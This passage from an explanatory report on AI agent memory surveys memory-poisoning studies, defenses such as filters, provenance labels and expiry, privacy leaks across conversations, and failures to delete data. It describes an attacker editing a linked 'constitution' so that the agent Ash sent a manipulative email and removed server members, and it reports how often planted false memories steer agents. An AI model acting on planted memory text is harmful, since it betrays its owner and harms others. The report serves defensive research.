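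Pulipaka and colleagues also tried attacks by hand on live websites. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts, and Kimi in 22 of 25. The researchers chose these attacks from ones that had already worked, so the counts show that the problem extends to real products but don't measure how often a new attack would succeed. ChatGPT's memory has changed since then. According to Digital Applied's *ChatGPT ‘Dreaming V3’ Memory* (2026), in June OpenAI began replacing ChatGPT's list of saved memories with a background process that updates memory automatically.

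### Why other studies report different rates

Dash and colleagues tested the model gpt-oss-120b in OpenClaw and in Hermes, an open-source agent from Nous Research. The agent in the *MemoryDojo* tests from the first section ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. The table compares these results with those of the other studies. For Dash and colleagues, the last column shows the storage rate multiplied by the later-use rate for each kind of attack, then averaged across the attacks.

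| Study and system | Hostile text stored | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pulipaka and colleagues, preferences and beliefs | 64–99.8% | 41–74% of related requests |
| Pulipaka and colleagues, agent actions | 6.5–97% | 3–66% of related requests |
| Dash and colleagues, OpenClaw | 34% | About 5% of related requests |
| Dash and colleagues, Hermes | 67% | About 43% of related requests |
| Yang and colleagues, ordinary attack | 61–99% | 8–21% of later tasks |
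| Yang and colleagues, attack tuned to the memory system | 77–100% | 9–46% of later tasks |
| Xu and colleagues, Nanobot's memory file | 8–67% | 8–53% of attacks, in at least one of five sessions |

The reported rates vary partly because the researchers counted different things. Pulipaka and colleagues asked about the subject of the false memory, whereas Yang and colleagues counted every later task in the series, whether or not the planted instruction could apply to it. A low rate per task can still mean frequent harm over time. When the memory system Memora already held about 50 ordinary conversations, hostile text affected only 5% of later tasks, but 45% of the series contained at least one affected task.

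How a system decides what to save also affects how many false memories it stores. Because saving is automatic in *MemoryDojo*, four of the five systems stored almost every attack. OpenClaw leaves more to the model's judgment, and it stored only 8% of false claims that looked like ordinary facts. Hermes has a looser policy and stored 65%.

Hermes also loads its memory at the start of each session, so stored text is present whatever the user asks. Dash and colleagues report that in the OpenClaw version they tested, the model saw a stored memory only if it searched for it. Versions that load `MEMORY.md` automatically may lack this protection, although the ban on promoting untrusted text should keep some hostile content out of that file. Dash and colleagues conclude that saving and loading memory more freely helps agents with long tasks but also makes them easier to poison.

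Hermes is not riskier in every comparison. When Xu and colleagues moved their memory attacks from Nanobot to Hermes, the success rate fell for all four models they tried, including from 53% to 28% for Qwen3-235B. Nanobot's standing instructions tell the model to apply saved preferences automatically and without confirmation, which probably helps explain why so many stored attacks worked there.

Tuning the wording changed when an attack worked as well as how often. Yang and colleagues' untuned hostile text was more likely to affect the task in which the agent read it than any given later task. In all five memory systems, the tuned text was more likely to affect a later task. With A-MEM, for example, it affected 19% of the first tasks and 44% of the later ones. An owner who sees the agent summarize a web page without incident therefore can't conclude that the page was harmless.

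### A remembered link to a document that changed

An attacker can also poison an agent's memory without planting a false entry. In the tenth case of the red-team experiment with Ash, the visiting researcher Negev persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for running the Discord server. They kept the text in a GitHub Gist, a web document that Negev could still edit after Ash saved the link in its memory file.

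Negev later added "holidays" to the constitution, with their own rules for agents. On a security test day, Ash was supposed to manipulate other agents into shutting down. On another holiday, agents could send professional emails on request without permission. When Negev asked Ash what day it was and told it to check the constitution, Ash followed the new rules and sent another agent a manipulative email. Negev also added a list of banned members. When asked to enforce it, Ash removed people from the server, including some of the researchers. Ash also gave other agents the link to the constitution without being prompted, so whoever controlled the document might have influenced them as well.

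The entry in Ash's memory was accurate throughout. A filter that inspected the link when Ash saved it would have found a harmless document, and a fresh session would have loaded the same link. The document changed outside the agent, so Ash's memory had no record of the change. Ash would have been safer saving a copy of the text its owner had approved and treating later versions as new, untrusted documents, although it would then have missed legitimate updates until the owner reviewed them.

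### Filtering what the agent saves

The simplest filter is an instruction to the model. Pulipaka and colleagues found that a simple warning against saving memories from documents had little effect on the GPT models, which still saved about 95% of false memories about preferences and beliefs. They then tried instructions refined by an automated search, and simple instructions combined with markers around outside content. The table shows the percentage of false memories saved under the original attack and under one adapted to the defense.

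| Model | No defense | Refined instructions, original / adapted attack | Instructions and markers, original / adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 0.0 / 2.6 | 16.0 / 26.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 1.2 / 15.2 | 1.8 / 2.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 | 6.2 / 64.6 | 3.4 / 3.0 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2 | 0.4 / 22–25 | 68.2 / 56.4 |

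The paper gives two figures for DeepSeek under the adapted attack, 21.8% and 25.2%. Neither defense was best for every model, so an owner who changes models would need to test the defenses again. With the simple or the refined instructions, the models still saved what users directly asked them to remember. But an assistant may also be useful because it picks up a deadline from an email without being told to, which a blanket rule against learning from documents would prevent.

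A dedicated filter can judge each memory entry separately. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, built one for an office assistant that reads emails and calendar invitations. In its strictest form, a model scores each proposed memory on seven points, including whether it could change the agent's behavior, whether it contradicts other memories and how much the agent should trust its source. A second model looks for signs that the entry manipulated the first model's scores. Another check screens memories again when a search returns them.

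Without the filter, about 98% of the attacks got into memory. The strictest filter reduced this to 15% on average for three of the four models tested, but 77% still got through with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. With the second screen added, fewer than 12% of attacks changed the behavior of agents running on the three stronger models, compared with 20% for Llama. Usefulness fell only slightly, with a 0-to-1 score for how closely answers matched the correct ones dropping by 0.01 to 0.04 in tests with A-MEM. The filter also requires up to two extra model calls per saved entry and further calls at retrieval. However, the attackers did not know about the filter, and Kimi's jump from 6% to 65% in the table above shows that attacks can succeed much more often when attackers know about a defense.

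Filters that look for commands are worse at catching plausible falsehoods. Dash and colleagues found that PromptArmor, a detector for prompt injection, caught 84% of attacks that contained recognizable instructions but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary content. It wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts, while another detector, DataFilter, flagged 53%, which would have made an agent nearly unusable. When Torres and colleagues tested PromptArmor with a different underlying model, it caught 85% of blunt instructions and 6% of politely worded ones. If a document gives a false address for a company's login page, nothing in the wording shows that the address is false, so the software has to compare it with a reliable record.

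Li and colleagues compared three defenses on four models. Without any defense, 31.8% of attacks succeeded. The rate fell to 21.4% with warnings in the instructions, 19.8% with a monitor on incoming content, and 16.4% with a monitor that also blocked unsafe writes to memory and skills. Such monitors usually judge one session at a time, and Azarafrooz (2026) found in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* that single-session checks can miss harm spread over several sessions.

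### Recording where a memory came from

With a record of where each memory came from, Alice's agent could tell that its note about invoices came from a supplier's web page and not from her. Xu and colleagues tested a crude version, in which the software wrapped all persistent memory in a marker labeling it untrusted. The attack success rate fell from 67% to 48% for Qwen3-235B, from 24% to 12% for GLM-5 and from 17% to 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents completed ordinary tasks slightly better than before.

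The improvement came almost entirely from agents saving less hostile text. Once the text was in memory, the marker rarely stopped them from acting on it. This is perhaps unsurprising, because the marker covered both Alice's real preferences and the attacker's additions, and an agent that distrusted all the marked text would have had no use for its memory.

Two other textual defenses from the same study had clearer drawbacks. General advice to treat memory with caution stopped every memory and scheduled attack on Claude, but its score on ordinary tasks fell from 88% to 79%. With the same advice, the success rate of memory attacks on Qwen rose from 53% to 72%. The researchers also told the agents that they could inspect their memory and delete anything suspicious, but none of them deleted or corrected any entries during the later sessions.

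Labels on individual entries give the agent more information. The filter by Torres and colleagues gives the user the highest trust score, followed by internal contacts, clients, and unknown outsiders. An attacker who forged a colleague's address would get a high score, so these scores need the same identity checks as commands do. If the agent acts on the supplier's false note and then records what it did, the new entry should keep the supplier's level of trust. Otherwise, the agent will treat someone else's claim as its own experience. Labeling also means that a real change of address from the supplier will get the same low trust as a false one until someone confirms it.

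### Asking the user to approve memories

Before saving the note about invoices, the agent could ask Alice whether it is right. She would probably notice that she had never said it. But an ordinary "yes" in the conversation is weak evidence of approval. In the tests by Dash and colleagues, one kind of attack made storage depend on an agreeable reply that users often give anyway. OpenClaw stored 68% of these attacks, a higher share than for any other kind. The request for approval should therefore reach her outside the conversation, as with dangerous commands, and show where the text came from.

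Approval also works poorly when saving happens in the background. A memory manager may process a conversation after it ends, when Alice has moved on, so approval requests would pile up. To limit them, the software could ask only about entries that come from outside sources and could affect payments, recipients or permissions. Even then, she can reject only what she recognizes as false. She knows whether she asked for copies of her invoices, but may not know which login page her company uses.

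### Limiting what a memory can authorize

Owners can also assume that some false memories will get through and restrict what the agent can do when it acts on them. Alice's invoice tool could send only to addresses on a list that the agent can't edit. The tool would then block the invoice even if the model followed the false note. Xu and colleagues recommend such limits because every defense they tested reached the model as text, alongside the planted instruction. They did not test these limits.

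One of their models, GLM-5, happened to behave in a similar way. It saved hostile text in 9 of 36 memory tests but acted on it in only 4. Its logs show no sign that it recognized the stored text as suspicious. When a note told it to send something to an address that looked external, it asked the user for confirmation and did not send without an answer. According to Xu and colleagues, the same caution made it less useful on ordinary tasks. A fixed list would also make an agent less useful, because Alice would have to add a new client's address before the agent could send the first invoice.

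Limits on tools and recipients don't catch every false fact. In a simulated online shop, Li and colleagues planted the wrong product number in a conversation with Qwen3.5-Flash. When the user later asked the agent to delete a discontinued product, it deleted the one the attacker had chosen. The user had authorized a deletion and the agent used the right tool, so a rule about who may delete products would have allowed the deletion. To catch the error, the software would have had to look up the number in the shop's own records.

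Limiting an assistant's permissions also does not prevent harm from bad advice. Pulipaka and colleagues found that memories designed to steer a user toward a product were among the easiest to plant. An assistant needs no special permission to recommend a brand, so the only protection is either to keep the false preference out of memory or to show the user which memory influenced the answer.

### Letting memories expire

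An expiry date limits how long a false memory can do harm, even if nobody discovers it. Without one, the passage of time protects some systems more than others. In series of up to 60 tasks, Yang and colleagues found that hostile text affected a smaller share of tasks after more than 30 sessions in four of the five memory systems. In Letta, which keeps part of its memory permanently in the context, the share stayed at about 15% throughout.

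A short expiry would do little against an attack on something Alice does every day, since the attacker needs only one related request. It would also erase things she wants the agent to keep, such as a food allergy she mentions once a year. The agent could keep her own statements for longer and drop claims from web pages after a few weeks, if it records the source of each memory reliably enough to tell the two apart.

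The software also has to count a memory's age from the date the agent first stored the information. If each use renewed a memory, a false note that matched Alice's routine requests would never expire. Copying a memory could also delay its expiry, so an entry that the agent writes in March about an instruction it read in January should expire with the original unless Alice has confirmed it.

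## Private facts that follow a user between conversations

An accurate memory stored under the right name can still do harm. Suppose Alice tells her assistant that she has type 1 diabetes so that it can plan her meals. A month later, she asks it to write to her employer's travel coordinator about a conference hotel. The assistant retrieves the fact and writes that she needs a room with a refrigerator because she is diabetic. Nobody has impersonated Alice or tampered with the assistant's memory, so neither an identity check nor a poisoning filter would stop the message.

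### A health fact in a work email

Contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of privacy, explains what went wrong. Under this theory, information should flow according to the norms of the setting where the person shared it. Whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on whom the fact is about, who passes it on, who receives it, what kind of fact it is and on what terms the person shared it. The assistant could properly mention Alice's diabetes in a message to her doctor. Telling the travel coordinator was inappropriate because Alice shared the fact for meal planning, and the coordinator is a colleague who can book the room without knowing it.

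The retrieval function $\rho(M_{t-1}, x_t, u_t)$ from earlier sections depends on who is asking but not on who will read the result. Alice's assistant also needs the recipient and purpose of the message, which would add a fourth argument, $\rho(M_{t-1}, x_t, u_t, r_t)$. The software can fill in $u_t$ from a login, but a login doesn't determine which facts suit a given $r_t$, so most assistants leave that judgment to the model.

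### How disclosures add up

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested that judgment with ten invented people. Each had about 147 recorded facts on subjects such as health, money, legal trouble and relationships. A model with all of a person's facts in its context wrote messages for about 46 tasks, such as applying for a loan or negotiating a lease. An average task called for about 7 of the facts, while about 84 were clearly inappropriate to share. The researchers did not score the rest.

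The researchers had GPT-5 judge which facts were appropriate from the viewpoints of someone very protective of privacy, someone pragmatic and someone unconcerned, and they counted only unanimous answers. They had each model write every message five times and measured the share of a person's facts that it revealed at least once where they did not belong. This was 15% for GPT-4o, 25% for GPT-5, 44% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 69% for Qwen-3 32B. GPT-4o also included the smallest share of the facts its tasks required, at 44%, compared with 59% for Claude Sonnet 4.

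In one message to a human resources office about a change in benefits, a model included the case number of the user's divorce. In another, a model told a landlord about a suspended nursing license. Models usually chose the right subject but included too much detail. GPT-5 gave a financial aid office most of the financial facts it needed and some it did not need.

These are worst-case rates, so they don't mean that 25% of GPT-5's messages contained a leak. After one task, GPT-5 had wrongly revealed 0.1% of a person's facts, and after 40 tasks, 9.6%. Writing each message five times raised the figure to 25.1%. If an assistant reveals a particular fact with probability $p$ each time it writes an unsuitable message, and the messages are independent, the chance of at least one disclosure in $n$ messages is

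$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

With $p$ at 1%, that comes to about 33% after 40 messages. Alice could therefore check several drafts and find nothing wrong, and the fact could still reach a colleague later that year.

The benchmark graded GPT-5 against labels GPT-5 had produced, which may have inflated its score. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports that the published dataset is missing many labels and that some memories make sense only alongside others. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) used the same benchmark to show that further training for helpfulness can make a model more likely to reveal private facts unasked.

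### Leaks that never name the condition

*CIMemories* counted a fact as revealed only if the message stated it in full. An assistant could pass that test by asking the hotel for "a mini-fridge for temperature-sensitive medication", even though the travel coordinator might well guess the full fact from that request.

*InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measured such hints in current models. The researchers gave ten invented users records that pointed to one of ten sensitive attributes, including diabetes, pregnancy, religion and financial distress. The assistant then answered routine requests about hotels, travel and meals. A second model read only the reply and offered up to three guesses about the user. The researchers subtracted the rate of correct guesses without the sensitive records from the rate with them, and scored only tasks that the assistant could complete without those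 records.

The table gives the percentage of cases in which at least one of five replies named the attribute or allowed a correct guess. The privacy instruction told the assistant not to overshare and to include only details the recipient needed.

| Model | Named | Guessed | Named, with privacy instruction | Guessed, with privacy instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3 | 40.8 | 0.0 | 25.2 |
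| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1 | 26.1 | 0.9 | 16.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7 | 19.4 | 0.0 | 16.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0 | 55.7 | 2.9 | 27.4 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2 | 61.3 | 14.7 | 37.4 |

The instruction nearly eliminated explicit disclosure in four of the models, and their replies still met the users' stated constraints about as often as before. In *CIMemories*, similar instructions also made GPT-5 leave out necessary facts. The newer models may be better at avoiding this, but their task was also easier, with about 30 memories per user and simpler requests.

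Removing the name of the condition from memory hardly helped. With the privacy instruction, GPT-6.1 Sol's rate of first guessable hints was 21.0% with the ordinary records and 20.6% when the records listed insulin and glucose monitors but not diabetes.

Huang and colleagues count the hint as a leak because Alice never chose to share it. The hint could be seen as considerate, since a diabetic traveler may want a refrigerator, but they point out that the assistant could ask whether the room has one without mentioning medicine. When a useful request would still give the condition away, they recommend that the assistant explain this and let the user decide.

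### Checking memories before the model writes

A filter can withhold the diabetes note before the model drafts the email. In *HEAMS*, Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026) tested such a filter on 729 message-writing tasks, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent. A separate model decided whether the task clearly needed each memory that a search returned, and it withheld sensitive facts when unsure.

| Memory | Messages with a leak | Helpful messages | Helpful and free of leaks |
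|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9% | 33.9% | 33.2% |
| Full history in the context | 69.0% | 94.7% | 29.1% |
| MilaMem, a searchable store | 57.6% | 74.9% | 30.9% |
| MilaMem with the filter | 31.8% | 70.1% | 46.0% |

Without the filter, all five memory systems in the study produced fewer helpful, leak-free messages than an agent with no memory. The filter reduced helpfulness by about 5 percentage points and nearly halved the leaks, but almost a third of messages still contained one. An instruction to the main model takes fewer resources and can also help. In *PrivacyBench* (2025), assistants leaked secrets in 15.8% of conversations, and a privacy instruction reduced this to 5.1%.

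### Replies that draw out more

An assistant's memory can also lead users to reveal more to the assistant itself. Suppose Alice once mentioned changing shifts. In a later session, the assistant suggests meals "for your night shifts at the hospital". She replies that she has only two this week, and the assistant saves its guess about her workplace because she did not correct it.

Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026), in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, simulated 300 users over 80 sessions, giving each user 24 personal attributes from US census data. Some assistants could consult their memory of earlier sessions and others could not, but the researchers kept the same kind of record for both. By the later sessions, a model could correctly infer more about users whose assistants had consulted their memory, and the gap generally widened over time.

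The assistants' replies seem to have caused the difference. Users' opening messages revealed attributes at about the same rate in both groups, but in later messages, users stated or confirmed an attribute 18.5% of the time with memory and 12.1% without. More than a third of the replies that used memory carried forward a personal detail from an earlier session.

Users had no good way to stop this leakage. Correcting a wrong guess reveals the right answer, while ignoring it lets the error become part of the record. Refusing to answer also reveals information. Simulated users without health insurance declined to discuss the subject more often than insured ones, and a refusal moved the model's next guess toward "not covered". A short instruction not to state or presuppose personal attributes reduced leakage to about the level without memory and kept most of the improvement in the replies.

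Simulated users may be more forthcoming than real ones. Kaneko and colleagues had only eight human participants, in a pilot, though all eight showed the same effect. *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (2026), which followed people over several sessions with an AI, links feeling remembered to deeper self-disclosure. It also found that people who enjoyed the sessions later rated the AI's memory more highly, so the influence may run both ways.

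A fuller record is more useful to an attacker. Lin and colleagues describe ADAM, a method that extracts new records by adapting its questions to an agent's earlier answers. Other attacks test whether the store contains a fact the attacker already suspects. *Isolated but Exposed* reports controlled tests in which an extraction attack still worked when the user's ordinary requests had little to do with the subject meant to trigger it.

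### Names deleted from the files

Alice might ask the agent to delete what it knows, but such a request can fail even when the agent tries to comply, as the seventh case in *Agents of Chaos* shows. Ash had published an account of its first week of work that named six researchers without their consent. One of them, Alex, complained on Discord and rejected each remedy as inadequate. Under this pressure, Ash removed the researchers' names, email addresses and research descriptions from `MEMORY.md` and its daily logs, and said that "the record is gone".

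Another researcher, Adam, then pointed out that Ash had acknowledged knowing Alex in a separate private conversation. The names were gone from the files, but the conversation about deleting them was still in the active session's context. Ash correctly explained the difference between its files and its session, but by then the explanation looked like an excuse, and Alex used the inconsistency to demand more.

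The files were probably not clean either. Ash offered to prove the deletion with a diff, which displays the removed lines, so the old text was still in the version history. The names could also have returned later through the daily notes that OpenClaw saves from each conversation. Ash would have done better to delete the conversation, start a new session, and clean the files from there. It still could not have recalled the copies it had already posted on Discord and Moltbook.

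### Where a deleted fact can survive

| Place | What may remain | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Session transcript | The user's words and any reply that repeats them | Deleting the conversation and ending the session |
| Summary or extracted fact | A paraphrase, perhaps merged with other facts | Finding and rewriting every derived entry |
| Search index | A numerical version of the text, from which much of the wording can be recovered | Rebuilding the index without the entry |
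| Database and version history | Deleted rows and earlier versions of files | Purging the history and overwriting free space |
| Backup | Everything stored on the day of the backup | Letting the backup expire, or repeating the deletion after a restore |
| Model provider's log | Requests that contained the fact | The provider's own deletion schedule |

Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, found that version 2.2.1 of Mem0 copies a memory's text into a history table when the memory is deleted. They also planted secrets in ten long conversations, had a model write memories from the conversations and then deleted the original messages. Someone who later obtained all the files and the current encryption keys could recover 70 of the 71 secrets. Encrypting each message under its own key and destroying that key still left 67 recoverable, because the model had copied them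 into other memories.

The remedy, Linera, makes the key of each memory depend on the keys of everything the model read when it wrote that memory. Destroying the key to Alice's message then makes every summary and fact derived from it unreadable, including copies in old backups. None of the 71 secrets could be recovered. How many derived memories are erased depends on how much the model reads at once. Forgetting 1% of the messages erased 73% of the derived memories when the model summarized whole sessions, but only 3.8% when it worked from four messages at a time. Linera can't erase a fact that Alice repeated in another message or that someone had already copied elsewhere.

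### When the user asks the agent to forget

Most systems do much worse when asked in ordinary language to forget a fact. Goel and colleagues made 100 such requests to each of five memory systems and counted a success only if the agent had known the fact beforehand and no longer revealed it afterward. MilaMem succeeded in 47% of cases and Letta in 19%. Mem0, the graph-based HippoRAG 2 and the system that kept the full history never succeeded. Requests to correct a fact succeeded at most 3.7% of the time. These rates partly reflect how the researchers connected the systems to the agent. Mem0, for instance, can delete a record by its number, but the test did not give the agent that option.

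An agent that keeps the whole transcript in its context has no memory store to edit. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) explains that a request to forget then works only if the model follows an instruction not to mention something it can still read. Even when MilaMem succeeds, it only hides deleted memories from search and keeps them in a raw log.

Other memories can reveal a deleted fact. If Alice deletes "I have diabetes", the assistant may still have her questions about insulin. *MemCut* (2026) contains 456 secrets, each with related evidence. Even after the systems had deleted the disclosure itself and ten more messages chosen by a model, a reader given the remaining evidence could recover 39% to 76% of the secrets.

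### Controls in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

Consumer assistants differ in what they let users delete. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) reports that ChatGPT users could delete a whole conversation or an item in the memory summary, but not a single message. Deleting the item left the conversation intact. In one example, a user asked ChatGPT to forget a fact, and the fact reappeared in the next exchange. Gemini users could delete individual messages, but after one user deleted those that mentioned living in Paris, Gemini's later replies still contained enough information to work out the city. These examples show that such failures occur, but they don't measure how often.

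Users have more control over what enters memory. In 2024, OpenAI introduced temporary chats, which ChatGPT does not use for memory, and in 2025 it added projects with separate memory. When Anthropic brought memory to Claude in 2025, it also gave each project a separate memory and let users read and edit the summary of what Claude remembered. Claude's incognito chats stay out of that memory. Google added temporary chats to Gemini the same year. At launch, Google still kept temporary chats for up to 72 hours, and OpenAI kept them for up to 30 days.

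Planning her meals in a separate project and writing the hotel email outside it would have protected Alice. But she would have to sort her conversations into projects before she knows which facts will matter, and a message to her doctor written inside a health project could still include more than the doctor needs.

Asking the agent what it knows is also an imperfect way for a user to view its memory. Goel and colleagues scored such answers from five systems for completeness, accuracy and sources, and the systems' averages ranged from 66% to 84%. A page that displays the stored entries directly is more reliable, though it may omit old conversations that the assistant can still search.

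### What the GDPR requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives some of these expectations legal force. It applies to organizations that decide how to use personal data, and exempts purely personal or household activity. Alice's use of a private agent at home may be exempt, but a company that provides an assistant, or runs one for its staff, is not.

Purpose limitation, in Article 5, requires an organization to collect data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes and not to use it later in ways incompatible with those purposes. Contextual integrity is a more specific standard. A company might name "personalized assistance" as its purpose and argue that this covers both the meal plan and the hotel email, although Alice would see them as quite different. Health data also has extra protection under Article 9, so the company needs a further justification,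 such as Alice's explicit consent.

Data minimization, also in Article 5, limits personal data to what is adequate, relevant and necessary for the purpose. The same article bars organizations from keeping data in identifiable form for longer than necessary. Saving every conversation in case it proves useful is hard to reconcile with either rule. Software can enforce a narrower policy, but imperfectly. When Goel and colleagues had a model screen new memories against rules such as "Do not retain the user's health information", MilaMem later recalled at most 16% of the prohibited facts but also lost about 16% of the permitted ones.

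Article 17 gives people a right to erasure in certain cases, for example when the organization no longer needs the data or when someone withdraws the consent it relied on. Exceptions include legal obligations and legal claims. The organization normally has a month to respond. Personal data means any information relating to an identifiable person, so it includes summaries and inferred facts about Alice as well as her own words. An agent that replies "I've forgotten that" has not erased the fact if a summary still contains it. The regulation contains no general exemption for search indexes or backups.

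### How little a security record can hold

Security, however, is a reason to keep private facts, because an agent can recognize a returning impostor only if someone has kept a record of that person. Colin, whom Ruth's agent refused in Discord, has the same data-protection rights as Ruth. Under the GDPR's recitals, network and information security is a legitimate interest, but only for processing that is strictly necessary and proportionate.

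As with the attack on Ash, Ruth's agent needs only the owner's account number on each platform to protect the customer file, so it doesn't need any record of Colin for that purpose.

To recognize Colin when he comes back, the software needs slightly more: his account number, the date, the kind of request the agent refused and an expiry date. It does not need his messages, display name or the agent's opinion of him. The software can keep this record outside the agent's memory and tell the model only that the account has a recent refusal, so the details never enter anyone else's conversation. It could also replace the account number with a code computed using a secret key, which would make a stolen list harder to use. The record would still be personal data, because whoever holds the key can link it to Colin.

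Catching him under a new account would mean comparing writing style, working hours or devices. Collecting that data about every visitor to catch a few impostors seems disproportionate when checking Ruth's number already protects the file.

The agent can also use less data to notice odd requests from Ruth's real account. Instead of keeping what she said, it could count the kinds of action she normally authorizes, which would show that she has never exported customer data. Lin and colleagues note that after a deletion, an audit record can preserve the links between memories without the deleted content. A list of deleted entry numbers is also useful, because without one, restoring last month's backup would bring back the deleted entry about Alice's diabetes.
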